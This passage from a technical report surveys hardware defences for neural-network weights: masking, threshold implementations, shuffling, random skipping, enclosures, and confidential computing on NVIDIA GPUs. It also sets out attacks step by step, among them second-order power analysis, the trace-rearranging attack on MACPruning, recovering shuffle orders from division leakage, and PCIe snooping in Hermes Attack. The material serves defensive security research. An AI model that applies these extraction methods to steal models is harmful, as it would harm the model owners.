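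A device that uses one kind of share for sums and the other for signs also has to convert between them. *ARMOR* (Shin, Lee and colleagues, 2026), a masked network in software, treats the activation function and the final search for the highest-scoring category as the main causes of extra computation. Both steps depend on extracting a sign.

### What first-order security promises

A masked circuit is first-order secure if no single value inside it depends on the secret. In the theoretical model, an attacker can probe any one wire. Security of order d means that d probes reveal nothing about the secret, which requires at least d + 1 shares. This guarantee holds only if the random numbers are fresh and unpredictable and the shares never mix physically.

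An attacker can get around first-order security by combining information from both shares. Suppose a device processes the two Boolean shares of a secret bit at the same moment, and its power consumption rises with the number of 1 bits:

| Secret bit | Possible shares | 1 bits in both shares | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0, or 1 and 1 | 0 or 2 | 1 |
| 1 | 0 and 1, or 1 and 0 | always 1 | 1 |

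The averages are equal, so ordinary CPA fails. But the signal varies when the secret is 0 and stays constant when it is 1. The attacker subtracts the average from every measurement and squares the result, which gives 1 for a secret 0 and 0 for a secret 1, then runs CPA on the squared traces. If the device processes the shares at different moments, the attacker multiplies the deviations at those two moments instead. This is called a second-order attack, and it usually takes more traces because squaring and multiplying also amplify the noise.

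### Glitches and threshold implementations

Signals take different times to travel through a circuit. A gate may briefly produce a wrong value, called a glitch, until all its inputs have arrived. Glitches are harmless in ordinary circuits, but they can undo masking.

Dubey, Cammarota and colleagues (2021), in *Guarding Machine Learning Hardware Against Physical Side-Channel Attacks*, explain how this happens in a common masked AND gate. The gate starts with a random bit r and adds the four products one after another with XOR. If r arrives late, the gate briefly calculates

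a₀b₀ ⊕ a₀b₁ = a₀ · (b₀ ⊕ b₁) = a₀ · b

Whenever a₀ is 1, the wire carries the secret bit b unmasked. Designers can insert flip-flops, which each hold one bit until the next clock tick, so that the inputs arrive together.

A threshold implementation prevents the problem by design. It splits each bit into three shares and calculates the AND in three separate parts:

c₁ = a₂b₂ ⊕ a₂b₃ ⊕ a₃b₂

c₂ = a₃b₃ ⊕ a₃b₁ ⊕ a₁b₃

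c₃ = a₁b₁ ⊕ a₁b₂ ⊕ a₂b₁

The circuit for c₁ never receives a₁ or b₁, so even its glitches can't reveal a or b. The other two circuits also each lack one share of each secret. The output shares must be uniformly random too, which may require extra random bits.

Domain-oriented masking needs only two shares for first-order security. It adds a random bit to each product that mixes shares and stores the result in a flip-flop before combining it with anything else.

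### The standard leakage test

To test a masked device, researchers usually send it one fixed input and many random inputs in a mixed order. They compare the two groups' average signals at every moment using Welch's t-test, with the same threshold as in BarraCUDA. The test is convenient because they don't have to guess a weight or choose a leakage model.

Passing the basic test means the researchers found no difference between the averages with their equipment and number of traces. More traces or a better probe might reveal one. The test doesn't detect second-order leaks, since those don't change the average. It can also miss signals that depend only on the weights, such as those produced when the device reads the weights from memory, because the weights are the same in both groups.

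Failing the test doesn't prove that an attacker can recover weights. For example, a device will fail when it loads an unmasked photograph, even though the attacker chose the photograph and so already knows it.

### MaskedNet

Most of the early masked accelerators come from Aydin Aysu's group at North Carolina State University, which also took part in the TPUXtract attack. *MaskedNet* (Dubey, Cammarota and Aysu, 2020) presented what it called the first defence of neural network hardware against power analysis. The network, which ran on a Kintex-7 FPGA, recognises handwritten digits. It has 784 inputs, three hidden layers of 1,024 neurons and ten outputs, with about 2.9 million weights, each +1 or −1.

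The circuit splits each pixel a into a random number r and the difference a − r, and sends the two shares through the same tree of adders one after the other. Because neural networks use ordinary subtraction, the difference can be negative, and its sign leaks information about the pixel. If r is random between 0 and 255, the difference is positive about 78% of the time for a pixel of 200 but only about 8% of the time for a pixel of 20.

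The researchers protected this sign bit by hiding instead of masking, with a circuit designed to draw the same power for a 0 as for a 1. They computed the activation function, which also outputs only a sign, with a chain of 19 masked lookup tables that passes a masked carry from one bit to the next.

They then attacked the circuit. CPA succeeded after 200 traces with the random number generator switched off, which removes the masking, but failed even with 100,000 traces when the generator was on. But a second-order attack on the masked activation function succeeded after about 3,700 traces. The hidden sign bit also leaked, with a clear difference after about 40,000 traces.

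The result of 100,000 traces is less impressive for the adder tree. In a separate test on the unprotected circuit, identifying a group of four weights there took about 45,000 traces, so the protected adders withstood only about twice as many. The attack on the unprotected tree worked even though the tree performs hundreds of additions at once, far more than the number of parallel operations on other FPGAs where CPA failed. It probably worked because the adders receive different pixels, whereas the parallel units on those FPGAs all received the same input.

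Masking multiplied the time per image by 2.3, from 3,192 to 7,248 clock cycles, and the number of lookup tables (an FPGA's basic logic elements) by 2.7. The paper's abstract gives 2.8 for latency and 2.3 for area, so the two figures seem to be swapped there.

### Masking every operation

*BoMaNet* (2020) removed the unmasked part of the circuit by using Boolean shares throughout. It breaks every addition into XOR and AND gates, and masks the AND gates with extra flip-flops to protect against glitches. Dubey and colleagues' 2021 paper describes this design in more detail and improves it. The network is almost the same as in MaskedNet, but it runs on a smaller Spartan-6 FPGA with a single adder.

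The masked adder takes 100 cycles to deliver a 20-bit sum. Waiting for each sum before adding the next number would make the network about 100 times slower, so the circuit works on 101 neurons in turn and returns to the first when its sum is ready. As a result, the masked network takes only about 3% longer than the unmasked one, but the circuitry for managing the 101 unfinished sums takes up more than half of the lookup tables. A faster adder, which needs 31 cycles, reduced this circuitry by two thirds.

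Masking also uses a lot of randomness. In the original adder, each bit position has three masked AND gates, and each gate needs a fresh random bit. A 20-bit addition therefore uses 60 random bits, and the roughly 2.9 million additions for one image use about 170 million bits. In the version with the faster adder and shuffling, the random number generators occupy over a third of the lookup tables.

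Dubey and colleagues ran the standard leakage test on the original design with two million traces. The design passed except at the beginning, where the circuit loads the pixels, which the attacker already knows. They tested the version with the faster adder for only parts of a run.

A second-order test of the whole circuit found no leak in one million traces. But when the researchers isolated the masked AND gate and built 32 copies to strengthen its signal, the leak was clear with 500,000 traces. The masking thus has the weakness expected in theory, although noise from the rest of the circuit hid it. As an additional defence, they shuffled the order of the computation by starting each layer at a random neuron, which required only 16 more lookup tables.

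The paper also tests a smaller masked AND gate that fits into a single lookup table. This gate cut the number of lookup tables in the whole design by a factor of about 2.7, but an adder built from these gates leaked after about 270,000 traces because of glitches inside the tables.

Dubey and colleagues suggest that the gate that uses fewer resources may still be good enough, since mathematical attacks can already extract similar networks with a few million queries. This is doubtful for their own network, because the attacks described earlier need ReLU neurons and precise numerical outputs, and this network uses a sign function and returns only a digit.

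Recording two million traces to test the network took a week and filled about 28 terabytes, and calculating one set of t values took three days. Researchers have tested masked encryption with 100 million traces, but recording that many from this network would take about a year.

### Changing the network to suit the masking

Integer arithmetic caused the sign leak in MaskedNet, and avoiding it with Boolean masking added a lot of overhead. In *ModuloNET*, Dubey, Ahmad and colleagues (2022) instead trained the network to work with modular arithmetic, so that the device can split numbers as in the example with 37 and nothing leaks through the sign. Sums use arithmetic shares, while the activation function uses Boolean shares with domain-oriented masking.

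The change had little effect on accuracy. In software, a network that classifies handwritten digits reached 98.77%, compared with 99.04% for the ordinary version. A convolutional network that classifies CIFAR-10 photographs reached 87.83%, compared with 88.60%.

The table compares each masked circuit with its own unprotected version:

| Design | Lookup tables | Flip-flops | Clock cycles |
|---|---|---|---|
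| MaskedNet | 2.7 times | 1.8 times | 2.3 times |
| All-Boolean, original adder | 5.4 times | 6.8 times | 1.03 times |
| All-Boolean, faster adder | 4.7 times | 6.6 times | 1.03 times |
| ModuloNET | 3 times | 4.5 times | almost unchanged |

MaskedNet's overhead ratios are low partly because its unprotected circuit was already large. MaskedNet used almost six times as many lookup tables as the original all-Boolean design but needed about 400 times fewer cycles per image. The 2021 paper calls 5.4 and 4.7 "area-delay" overheads, but they are the ratios for lookup tables alone.

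ModuloNET passed the leakage test with one million traces in each group. Dubey and colleagues also proved that the main neural network operations are first-order secure even with glitches. Their security proof for the circuits that convert between the two kinds of shares assumes no glitches.

The circuit splits the inputs into shares and applies the real weights to them, so the weights remain unmasked. The researchers say that ordinary CPA can't exploit this but a template attack might. They did not consider template attacks, which is a significant gap if buyers can practise on the same type of device with their own models.

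### Larger numbers and three shares

Networks whose weights are only +1 or −1 need no multipliers, but most products use weights with more bits. A threshold implementation of an ordinary multiply-and-add circuit would increase an accelerator's energy use 37.9 times, according to Lee and colleagues.

An MIT chip that Maji, Banerjee and colleagues presented at ISSCC in 2022 avoids most of this overhead by allowing only powers of two as weights. Multiplying by a power of two shifts the bits, and the chip can shift each share separately. Doubling the Boolean shares 200 and 237, for example, gives 400 and 474, and 400 ⊕ 474 = 74, which is twice 37. Adding up the products is still difficult, because they may no longer be independent and uniformly random. The designers added fresh random bits where they couldn't avoid combining dependent shares.

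Lee and colleagues, two of whom also worked on the chip, report that the finished design needs 64% more area and 5.5 times as much energy. They also report that the restriction on the weights has a negligible effect on accuracy in tasks such as detecting irregular heartbeats or epileptic seizures. These tasks are much simpler than recognising objects in photographs.

In 2024, Brosch, Probst and colleagues extended arithmetic masking to fixed-point numbers with several bits. Lee and colleagues consider this more practical than earlier designs and note that it begins to reduce the need for random numbers by reusing some. Reuse saves circuitry, but they want more research on how much it weakens security.

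Researchers have also applied Boolean masking to a digital chip that computes inside its memory. The designers chose XNOR gates for the multiplications because a chip can apply XNOR to Boolean shares almost as easily as XOR. It is still unclear how to protect analog chips, such as the one from which Wilhelmstätter and colleagues reconstructed a brain scan, without making their calculations less accurate.

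### Masking in software

A manufacturer can also mask a network in software, without designing a new chip. *Masking Feedforward Neural Networks Against Power Analysis Attacks* reports that this makes a network about two to five times slower. *ARMOR* improved performance by 42% over the best previous software method, mainly by extracting signs with lookup tables. Shin and colleagues also found that some earlier masked operations gave wrong results and made the network less accurate, so they removed those operations. Their test network is small. The published code uses 784 inputs, 512 hidden neurons and ten outputs, about 407,000 weights in total, and measures speed on an Intel or AMD processor.

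Software masking depends on the processor keeping the shares apart, which the programmer can't fully control. Many fast processors execute instructions out of order, whenever their data are ready, so two shares that are far apart in the program may interact inside the chip. In *Masking Out of Order*, Desmet, Kundu and Verbauwhede (2026) measured the power consumption of such processors running masked encryption and found several causes of leakage. They did not test neural networks, but a masked network relies on the same separation of shares.

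### Distance from commercial products

The three FPGA networks from Aysu's group have up to 2.9 million one-bit weights, which take up less than 0.4 MB. ResNet-50, which runs on Google's Edge TPU, has about 25 million weights, or roughly 70 times as much data at eight bits per weight. The Llama model in Taalas's HC1 has eight billion weights.

It is uncertain how the overhead of masking would grow with larger networks. MaskedNet's designers expect it to rise roughly in proportion to the number of neurons, layers and bits. Lee and colleagues warn that constant conversion between arithmetic and Boolean shares could make the overhead prohibitive in large networks with many layers, and that results from small FPGA designs may not carry over to floating-point numbers. The designs so far support their caution, since the MIT chip needed restricted weights to limit the overhead.

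Even the MIT chip's overhead would be hard to accept in many products. If masking increased the Edge TPU's energy use by the same factor of 5.5, the chip would need about 11 watts instead of 2 to run at the same speed. That would be easier to accept in a small medical sensor that makes one decision every few seconds than in a camera analysing video.

No commercial accelerator is publicly known to mask its model computation. On NVIDIA's Jetson and AMD's FPGA accelerator, researchers recovered weights with first-order attacks, which masking should have prevented. A manufacturer could use masking without announcing it, but it would have little reason to keep such a resource-intensive security feature secret.

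## Shielding, noise, shuffling and random skipping

Hiding makes a device's signal weaker, noisier or less regular with little or no change to the values the device processes, whereas masking changes those values. Hiding usually adds much less overhead than masking, but the signal still depends on the weights, so an attacker who collects enough traces can recover them.

The number of traces he needs depends on the correlation r between the right prediction and the signal:

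N ≈ c / r²

The constant c depends on how certain the attacker wants to be. If an attack takes 1,000 traces at a correlation of 0.2, it takes 4,000 at 0.1 and 100,000 at 0.02. Even 100,000 may be too few to protect a small device, because an attacker can record that many in about 17 minutes from a microcontroller that runs its network 100 times a second.

### Metal enclosures

When radio waves hit a metal case, they drive currents in the metal, which produce waves that largely cancel the original ones on the other side. Gaps make the case less effective, especially once they are about half a wavelength long. The graphics card that researchers measured from 100 centimetres away emitted at 2,565 MHz, a wavelength of about 12 centimetres. A 6-centimetre slot would let much of that signal out, while ventilation holes a few millimetres wide would let out very little. Cables can also carry the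 signal outside unless the designer filters them.

If a case reduced the field to a tenth, the attacker would need about 100 times as many traces, or 200 million instead of the two million in that experiment. This assumes that most of the noise comes from the attacker's receiver and the surroundings, because the case would weaken the chip's own noise as much as its signal and leave their ratio unchanged.

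A device's owner can open the case and remove a metal lid, just as researchers removed the heat sinks from the Edge TPU and the Jetson to get a better signal. The owner can also measure the power supply instead of the radiation. *BlackJack* (Ganesan, Fishkin and colleagues, 2023) notes that recording power traces requires only access to the device's supply voltage.

Other enclosures detect when someone opens them. Banks store keys in security modules of this kind. The highest level of FIPS 140-3, the US standard for such modules, requires a protective envelope that detects a break-in and erases the secrets inside. A typical envelope contains a mesh of fine conductive tracks. Drilling through the mesh breaks a track, and a battery-powered circuit then erases the key.

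A manufacturer of AI devices could keep the encrypted model in ordinary memory and erase only the key, which is much smaller. But a sealed envelope makes the chip harder to cool and the device harder to repair, and a false alarm would disable a customer's machine. The module would also need filters on its power supply, because an attacker can measure the current in the cable without opening the module.

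Published evidence of either kind of enclosure on AI devices is scarce. The Edge TPU and Jetson boards kept working after researchers removed their heat sinks, but these were development boards, so they are weak evidence about finished products. The tamper-resistant module in *AI Security Priorities* was still a proposal in July 2026.

### Noise and balanced circuits

A designer can add noise with a circuit that switches at random while the network runs. When noise dominates the measurement, doubling it halves the correlation, so the attacker needs four times as many traces. The benefit may be smaller for a whole network. *ML Models Are Not Ciphers* reports a simulation in which doubling the noise from 4 to 8 bits only doubled the number of traces needed for a working copy. The extra circuit also uses power all the time, which matters in a battery-powered device.

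Varying the timing can hide part of the architecture. *A Desynchronization-Based Countermeasure Against Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks* (Breier, Jap and colleagues, 2023) uses this method to make activation functions harder to identify by their duration.

Balanced circuits are designed to eliminate the signal. Each bit travels on two wires, one carrying the bit and the other its opposite. Both wires start each cycle at 0, and then exactly one switches to 1, whatever the bit's value. If the two wires were electrically identical, the power consumption would be the same for either value of the bit.

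The two wires in a pair differ slightly in practice. Dubey and colleagues explain that it is difficult for the design software to match both their electrical load and their timing, as it must. They add that an attack with a probe held close to the chip has broken even a well-balanced circuit, probably because the probe picks up one wire more strongly than the other. The sign bit in MaskedNet also leaked, although this technique was meant to protect it.

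### Calculating in random order

A neuron's sum doesn't depend on the order of its products, and the neurons in a layer don't depend on one another, so the device can compute both in a random order. Batina and colleagues proposed shuffling the multiplications as a defence in 2018, but warned that the necessary random number generator takes up a lot of circuitry and slows the device down.

Suppose a neuron computes seven products. After shuffling, the product the attacker wants occurs at a given moment in only one run out of seven. The correlation at that moment falls to a seventh, so the attacker needs 7² = 49 times as many traces. If the attacker instead adds up the signal at all seven moments in each trace, the sum always includes the product he wants, along with seven moments' worth of noise. The correlation then falls only by a factor of √7, and he needs just seven times as many traces.

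In *Counteract Side-Channel Analysis of Neural Networks by Shuffling* (2022), Brosch, Probst and Sigl shuffled the order of both neurons and products in software on a microcontroller. According to *Make Shuffling Great Again*, they estimated that an attack on a network with layers of only 15, 10 and 10 neurons would take about 47 million measurements. They also prevented the attacker from setting all the other inputs to zero, which would have made the attack much easier. Their shuffling made the network 18% slower.

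Starting each layer at a random neuron, as in Dubey and colleagues' masked FPGA network, uses fewer resources than full shuffling. With 1,024 possible starting points, the square rule means that an attacker would in theory need 1,024², or about a million, times as many traces. Adding up all the positions might reduce that factor to about 1,024. Dubey and colleagues also considered whether an attacker could get around shuffling by analysing traces by frequency instead of by time. They found no leak this way in two million traces, but the network was also masked.

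### Reading the random order

Shuffling fails if the attacker can find out the order. Software usually creates it with the Fisher-Yates algorithm, which goes through a list from the end and swaps each item with a randomly chosen one at or before its position. With four items, numbered from position 0, it might work like this:

| Random number | Divided by | Remainder | Swap positions | List afterwards |
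|---|---|---|---|---|
| | | | | A, B, C, D |
| 10 | 4 | 2 | 3 and 2 | A, B, D, C |
| 7 | 3 | 1 | 2 and 1 | A, D, B, C |
| 4 | 2 | 0 | 1 and 0 | D, A, B, C |

The small ARM processor that Ganesan and colleagues tested has no circuit for division, so it divides by repeated shifting and subtracting. The time and power this takes depend on the numbers. The attacker knows the divisors, because they count down by one. The researchers trained classifiers that correctly identified the random number from a single trace every time. The attacker can then repeat the swaps, put the pieces of each trace back in their original order and run correlation power analysis (CPA) as usual. Ganesan and colleagues concluded that software shuffling gave no protection against this attack.

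BlackJack, a proposed hardware unit, chooses the order of the products without performing division. It splits the products into up to 16 groups and takes each next product from a group picked at random. Its designers estimate that it adds 2.46% to the area of a small ARM chip, 3.28% to its power consumption and 0.56% to the running time.

An attack would probably take far less time than the centuries they claim. They multiply the number of traces by the number of possible orders, which is about 10⁸⁹ for a neuron with 64 weights, but an attacker doesn't need to see every order. By the square rule, he needs 64² = 4,096 times as many traces as the unprotected attack, which took 100. That is about 410,000 traces, which he could collect in seven minutes at the 1,000 traces a second that the researchers assume. The true number is probably higher, because a random order also makes the earlier partial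 sums unpredictable.

The researchers tested shuffling with 200 traces and found no change with 1,000. In their example with 16 weights, the attack had succeeded after 30 traces without protection. By the square rule, it would need 30 × 16² = 7,680 traces with shuffling, so an attack with 1,000 would fail even if the real protection were modest. The researchers also tested shuffled software orders prepared in advance, not a finished chip with BlackJack.

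*Make Shuffling Great Again* fixes the software method for chips without such a unit. Suppose the program needs the remainder of 10 divided by 7, which is 3. It first multiplies 10 by a secret number, say 3, and divides the result, 30, by 7. An attacker may read the remainder, 2, from the trace. The program then multiplies 2 by 5, which undoes the multiplication by 3 because 3 × 5 = 15 leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 7. The result is 10, and the program finds its remainder, 3, by comparing and subtracting instead of dividing. The program also adds a random multiple of 7 before the first division, so the attacker can't work out the secret number from many runs.

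Without protection, CPA recovered a weight from this network after a few hundred traces. With the repaired shuffling, it could not recover the weight from 50,000 traces, although it still found the sign. The square rule predicts that shuffling a neuron with seven inputs multiplies the traces needed by 49, so the defence did at least as well as expected. The protected network was 4% to 10% slower than an unshuffled one.

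However, the published algorithm still uses comparisons to decide whether to subtract. If the compiled program branches on these comparisons, its timing could reveal the order again. The researchers showed that their method resists the attack on division but did not report measuring this possible timing leak. They also left attacks that combine several points in a trace to future work.

### Channel-level parallelism

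Parallel circuits mix the signals of several weights, and a designer can use this as a defense. In the one-page paper *Defending Side-Channel Attacks in Convolutional Neural Networks with Channel-Level Parallelization* (2025), Zhu, Lin and Zhou rearranged the first convolution layer of three networks on an FPGA. The new circuit takes one input value at a time and multiplies it by weights from several output channels at once, so the products all depend on the same input, as in the rows of units that the Munich researchers tested.

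The attack's average success rate fell from 97.13% to 5.46%. It was still about 24% for LeNet-5, which has only six channels to run in parallel, but below 4.5% for VGG-16 and MobileNet with 8 to 32 channels. This fits the Munich result that CPA stopped working at about eight units on a real FPGA. For VGG-16 and MobileNet, the correct weight's average rank was between 100th and 130th among 256 candidates, close to the 128th or 129th expected from guessing.

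This defence needs no random numbers, and a designer may want the parallelism for speed anyway. But Zhu and colleagues do not say how many traces their attacker used, and they tested only the first layer. They also measured the whole chip's power consumption, as another customer on a shared FPGA might, whereas an owner with a small probe may be able to pick out a few channels. Small networks with few channels get little protection.

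### MACPruning

A device can also leave out some of the calculation. Neural networks, like people, can often recognise a picture with parts missing, so the microcontroller defence in *MACPruning* (Ding, Gongye and colleagues, 2025) randomly ignores some pixels in each run and skips the multiplications that use them. It does this only in the first layer, which the attacker has to recover before any other.

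Skipping a product makes the later ones happen earlier and changes the partial sum, so an attacker can't be certain of either the timing or the sum. If the device performs each product with a probability of one half, there are 2ʲ⁻¹ ways to perform or skip the products before the jth. An attacker who predicts the sum for only one of them is right in one run out of 2ʲ, because the jth product must also be performed. By the square rule, the attack needs 4ʲ times as many traces as without skipping. The fifth weight therefore takes 1,024 times as many, and each further weight takes four times as many as the last.

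Ding and colleagues measured the signal on a Cortex-M4 microcontroller with 100,000 traces at a time, and the results agreed well with their formula. But they also calculated a limit for a stronger attacker who could combine all histories with the same number of skipped products. This attacker would need far fewer traces:

| Position of the weight | Increase in traces if the attacker predicts one history | Increase if he combines histories |
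|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4 times | 4 times |
| 5 | 1,024 times | 28 times |
| 10 | 1 million times | 66 times |
| 20 | 1.1 trillion times | 129 times |
| 100 | 10⁶⁰ times | 631 times |

The last column is calculated from the researchers' formula and grows by only about six for each additional weight, so the increase is no longer exponential. The researchers considered such an attack very difficult and did not try it. They also argued that it would leave most of the weights in a large first layer safe, because they regarded a thousandfold increase as enough protection.

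Skipping pixels at random makes the network less accurate. Ding and colleagues therefore trained a map of the most important pixels, which are mostly near the centre of the image, and the device never skips these. In one test, it always used the most important 40% of pixels and used each of the others half the time. MobileNetV2's accuracy on small colour photographs fell by 1.72% of its original value, compared with 3.48% when the device skipped the same share of pixels without a map. The network took 0.61% longer to run.

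### How the skipping gave itself away

In January 2026, Casalino and colleagues published an attack that made the skipping visible. For every pixel, the program first checks whether it is important. If not, it checks a random bit to decide whether to skip the product. These checks are branches, so an important product, an unimportant one that the device performs and a skipped one each leave a pattern of a different length and shape in the trace. The attack works as follows:

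1. Learn the three patterns from knowledge of the program and the processor.
2. Slide them along each trace and label every product as important, performed or skipped.
3. Set the skipped pixels to zero in the input images, so that the predicted partial sums match what the device really calculated.
4. Cut out the parts of each trace with important products and join them. These parts now line up in all the traces.
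5. Run ordinary CPA.

The attacker no longer has to guess among the possible histories, because he can read the right one from each trace. Casalino and colleagues tested this on a small network whose first layer had five neurons with 32 inputs each. They attacked seven weights of each neuron with up to 50,000 traces:

| | Important weights recovered | Unimportant weights recovered |
|---|---|---|
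| No protection | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |
| MACPruning, ordinary CPA | 3 of 25 | 0 of 10 |
| MACPruning, with the traces rearranged | 24 of 25 | 10 of 10 |

The attack therefore recovered 96% of the important weights it targeted, as many as without the defence. It also recovered unimportant weights, which the researchers had not expected. On this processor, a weight could still leak while the next product was running, and in this network an important product followed each unimportant one they attacked.

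Casalino and colleagues gave the attacker the correct earlier weights each time and didn't attack the first weight of any neuron, so they did not extract a complete layer. Ding and colleagues had not released their program, so Casalino and colleagues wrote their own version from the description. Its patterns may differ from the original's, but the original description also includes a conditional check before each product.

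Removing the branches would not fix the problem. Casalino and colleagues describe a version in which important products and performed unimportant ones look the same. The attacker can still see which products the device skips, and over several runs this reveals the important ones. Take five products, of which the second and fifth are important:

| | Product 1 | Product 2 | Product 3 | Product 4 | Product 5 |
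|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Run 1 | performed | performed | skipped | performed | performed |
| Run 2 | skipped | performed | performed | performed | performed |
| Run 3 | performed | performed | skipped | skipped | performed |

After two runs, the fourth product could still be important, but the third run rules it out. If the device skips unimportant products half the time, the chance that it performs a given one in 20 runs in a row is about one in a million. The important products stand out because the device can't skip them without losing accuracy. Their weights are also the ones a thief most needs for a working copy.

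Casalino and colleagues did not measure an attack on this version, but their argument is convincing as long as a skipped product looks different from a performed one. A program could instead perform every product and discard some results. That might hide which results it discards, but it would lose the time saved by skipping, and the researchers did not examine it.

### Who tests a defence

MACPruning's designers measured their defence, and the results matched their theory. But both the theory and the measurements considered only attackers who ignore the skipping or, at best, combine the possible histories, not one who reads the device's random choices from the trace. Software shuffling failed against this kind of attack when Ganesan and colleagues examined the division that produced the order. More resource-intensive defences can have similar gaps. *Make Shuffling Great Again* reports that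 researchers later used power leakage caused by heat to break ModuloNET, a masked network that had passed its designers' leakage test.

A designer's figure for the number of traces is therefore only reliable if the attack used to measure it was strong. The figures for BlackJack, the repaired software shuffling and channel-level parallelism all come from the people who proposed these defences, and a manufacturer shouldn't rely on them until outsiders have tried to break the defences. This is easier if the designers publish their programs and measurements, as Casalino and colleagues did with their attack. Finding a flaw before production is also cheaper, because a manufacturer can update shuffling software on devices already sold but can't replace their circuits.

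## Encrypted memory and confidential computing

Masking and hiding protect a model while a chip runs it, but they don't stop a thief from copying the file or reading the memory. Confidential computing blocks these attacks by keeping the model encrypted outside the processor and releasing the key only to approved software. This is the strongest argument for hardware protection, because software encryption alone could not protect models in phone apps from these attacks.

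The approved software runs in a trusted execution environment (TEE). In 2022, ETSI knew of no TEE for AI processors, but NVIDIA has since built one into its data-centre GPUs, starting with the H100. NVIDIA's *Confidential AI Solutions* says Deepgram and Fortanix use this TEE to protect the weights of speech models.

### From encrypted weights to a running model

Pattern Labs and Anthropic's *Confidential Inference Systems* (2025) explains how to run a model on a machine whose operator the owner doesn't trust. Pattern Labs is a security company, and Anthropic develops the Claude language models. Their design works roughly like this:

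1. The owner encrypts the model and puts the file in ordinary storage. The key stays on a key server.
2. The machine's operator starts a loading program inside the TEE. This program contains no secrets, so anyone may inspect it.
3. The hardware calculates a hash of the program, a short number that changes if anyone alters the code. It signs the hash together with a public key that the program has just generated. This signed proof of what is running is a remote attestation.
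4. The key server checks the signature and compares the hash with the approved one. If both are correct, it encrypts the model's key with the program's public key and sends it back.
5. The program uses its matching private key to recover the model's key, then decrypts the weights inside the protected memory.

A thief who copies the file gets only encrypted data. If the thief changes the loading program to save the weights to disk, the program's hash no longer matches and the key server does not send the key.

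The key server is an obvious target. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe an attacker who takes over an administrator's account at a cloud provider, finds the encrypted weights and edits one rule to give himself access to the key. An owner can avoid this by running the key server on a separate machine or inside the TEE, but a secure key server is difficult to build. The server must also reject old versions of the loading program. Otherwise, an attacker could start an old version with a known flaw, obtain the key legitimately and use the flaw to steal the weights.

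### Listening to the connection between processor and GPU

The weights also have to reach the accelerator. Pattern Labs and Anthropic describe designs in which the TEE on the main processor gets exclusive access to an accelerator that has no encryption of its own. They warn that this is "not airtight", because the data crosses the connection between them unencrypted.

In many computers, the GPU is on a separate card and exchanges data with the processor over a standard connection called PCIe. In *Hermes Attack*, Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2020) showed what an attacker can learn by recording this traffic with a protocol analyser, a commercial instrument for testing PCIe devices. They assumed that the manufacturer had protected the processor and the GPU well and left only the connection unprotected.

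The weights crossed the connection to the GPU unencrypted, but they were hard to find. Running a network on a single image produced one to four million packets, many of them out of order, and only 1% to 2% were useful. NVIDIA also doesn't document the commands in these packets.

The researchers therefore first studied networks they knew. Each type of layer used its own small GPU programs, so they listed which programs belonged to which type. When they recorded a secret network, they looked up its programs in this list to identify the layers. The memory addresses showed how the layers were connected, since one layer reads its input from where another has written its output. Each program also received the address of its weights, which the researchers used to find the packets that had delivered them.

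Zhu and colleagues tested the attack on three models of NVIDIA graphics card:

| Network | Weights | Accuracy of the original | Accuracy of the copy | Time to rebuild |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Handwritten digits | 544,522 | 98.25% | 98.25% | 5 to 11 minutes |
| VGG-16 | 15,001,418 | 93.59% | 93.59% | 11 to 17 minutes |
| ResNet-20 | 274,442 | 91.45% | 91.45% | 6 to 10 minutes |

Hermes Attack reports recovering the same weights as in the original models. The attack reads the weights directly, so it needs no statistical analysis, and NVIDIA's closed software only meant more preparation. BarraCUDA, by contrast, needed ten days of measurements for two layers.

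The analyser's memory limited the size of the model it could capture. It held 4 GB of traffic in each direction, and the traffic for a 500 MB version of VGG-16 slightly exceeded this because of the extra data sent with the weights. Zhu and colleagues pointed to a newer analyser with up to 64 GB. They considered disguising the commands to defend against the attack, but expected this only to delay an attacker. Encrypting the connection would work, but the GPUs they tested didn't support it.

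### What NVIDIA's newer GPUs encrypt

*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (2026) describes the protection on Blackwell, which encrypts the PCIe connection and the NVLink connections between GPUs. The processor and the GPU each produce an attestation, and the GPU releases the session keys only after the attestation checks succeed. Someone with a protocol analyser on these connections would record only encrypted packets.

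According to an article in ACM Queue, the H100 also prevents the hypervisor, the program a cloud operator uses to manage customers' virtual machines, from reading the GPU's memory. It switches off the performance counters, which software could otherwise use for side-channel attacks. Developers can turn the counters back on in a special mode, but the attestation shows this, so a key server can refuse to send the key.

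*NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing*, a set of technical notes on the design, explains that the weights are still unencrypted in the protected part of the GPU's memory, because the GPU has to calculate with them. Access rules keep other software out, and the memory sits in the same package as the processor, so there are no exposed wires to tap. The notes list opening the package and probing the memory as out of scope. Encrypting the connections also does not hide the power and electromagnetic signals from the calculation.

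Outsiders cannot easily check the whole design. *NVIDIA GPU Confidential Computing Demystified* (2025) reports a lack of public specifications and pieces the design together from scattered information. NVIDIA acknowledges in its release notes for the H100 generation that the system could not change its encryption keys during operation. Users had to restart their virtual machines to get a new key, and an attacker with physical access could record encrypted data and try to break the existing one. This risk is theoretical and much less serious than sending the weights unencrypted.

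### What memory addresses reveal

A processor that encrypts its memory usually still sends the addresses unencrypted, because the memory chips need them to find the data. In *Reverse Engineering Convolutional Neural Networks*, Hua and colleagues (2018) used these addresses to work out the architecture of networks running on an accelerator. The attacker in their study chooses the inputs and sees which addresses the chip reads and writes, but can't decrypt the contents.

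Suppose an attacker sends the chip a colour photograph of 32 × 32 pixels. While the first layer runs, the chip reads 432 values from an area to which it never writes, so these are probably the weights. It writes 16,384 values elsewhere, which the next layer then reads. If the layer has C filters of F × F weights for each of the three colours, and its output image is W values wide, then

3 · F² · C = 432

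W² · C = 16,384

The first equation allows filter widths of 1, 2, 3, 4, 6 or 12. Only 3, 6 and 12 also give a whole number for W, and 6 and 12 would make the output image larger than the photograph. The layer must therefore have 16 filters of 3 × 3.

This example leaves out biases and assumes that the attacker can count individual values. In practice, several architectures may fit the observations. Hua and colleagues trained the candidate architectures for SqueezeNet, an image-recognition network, for three passes through the training data, compared with about 70 in the original training. The candidates already differed clearly in accuracy by then, so an attacker could quickly discard the poor ones.

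The addresses can also reveal something about the weights if the accelerator saves time by not writing zeros to memory. The attacker changes an input until the accelerator writes one fewer value, which means ReLU has just set a neuron's output to zero. As in the timing attack on microcontrollers, this gives a ratio between a weight and the bias. In their comparison of earlier attacks, Zhu and colleagues credit Hua and colleagues with recovering the architecture but only part of the weights.

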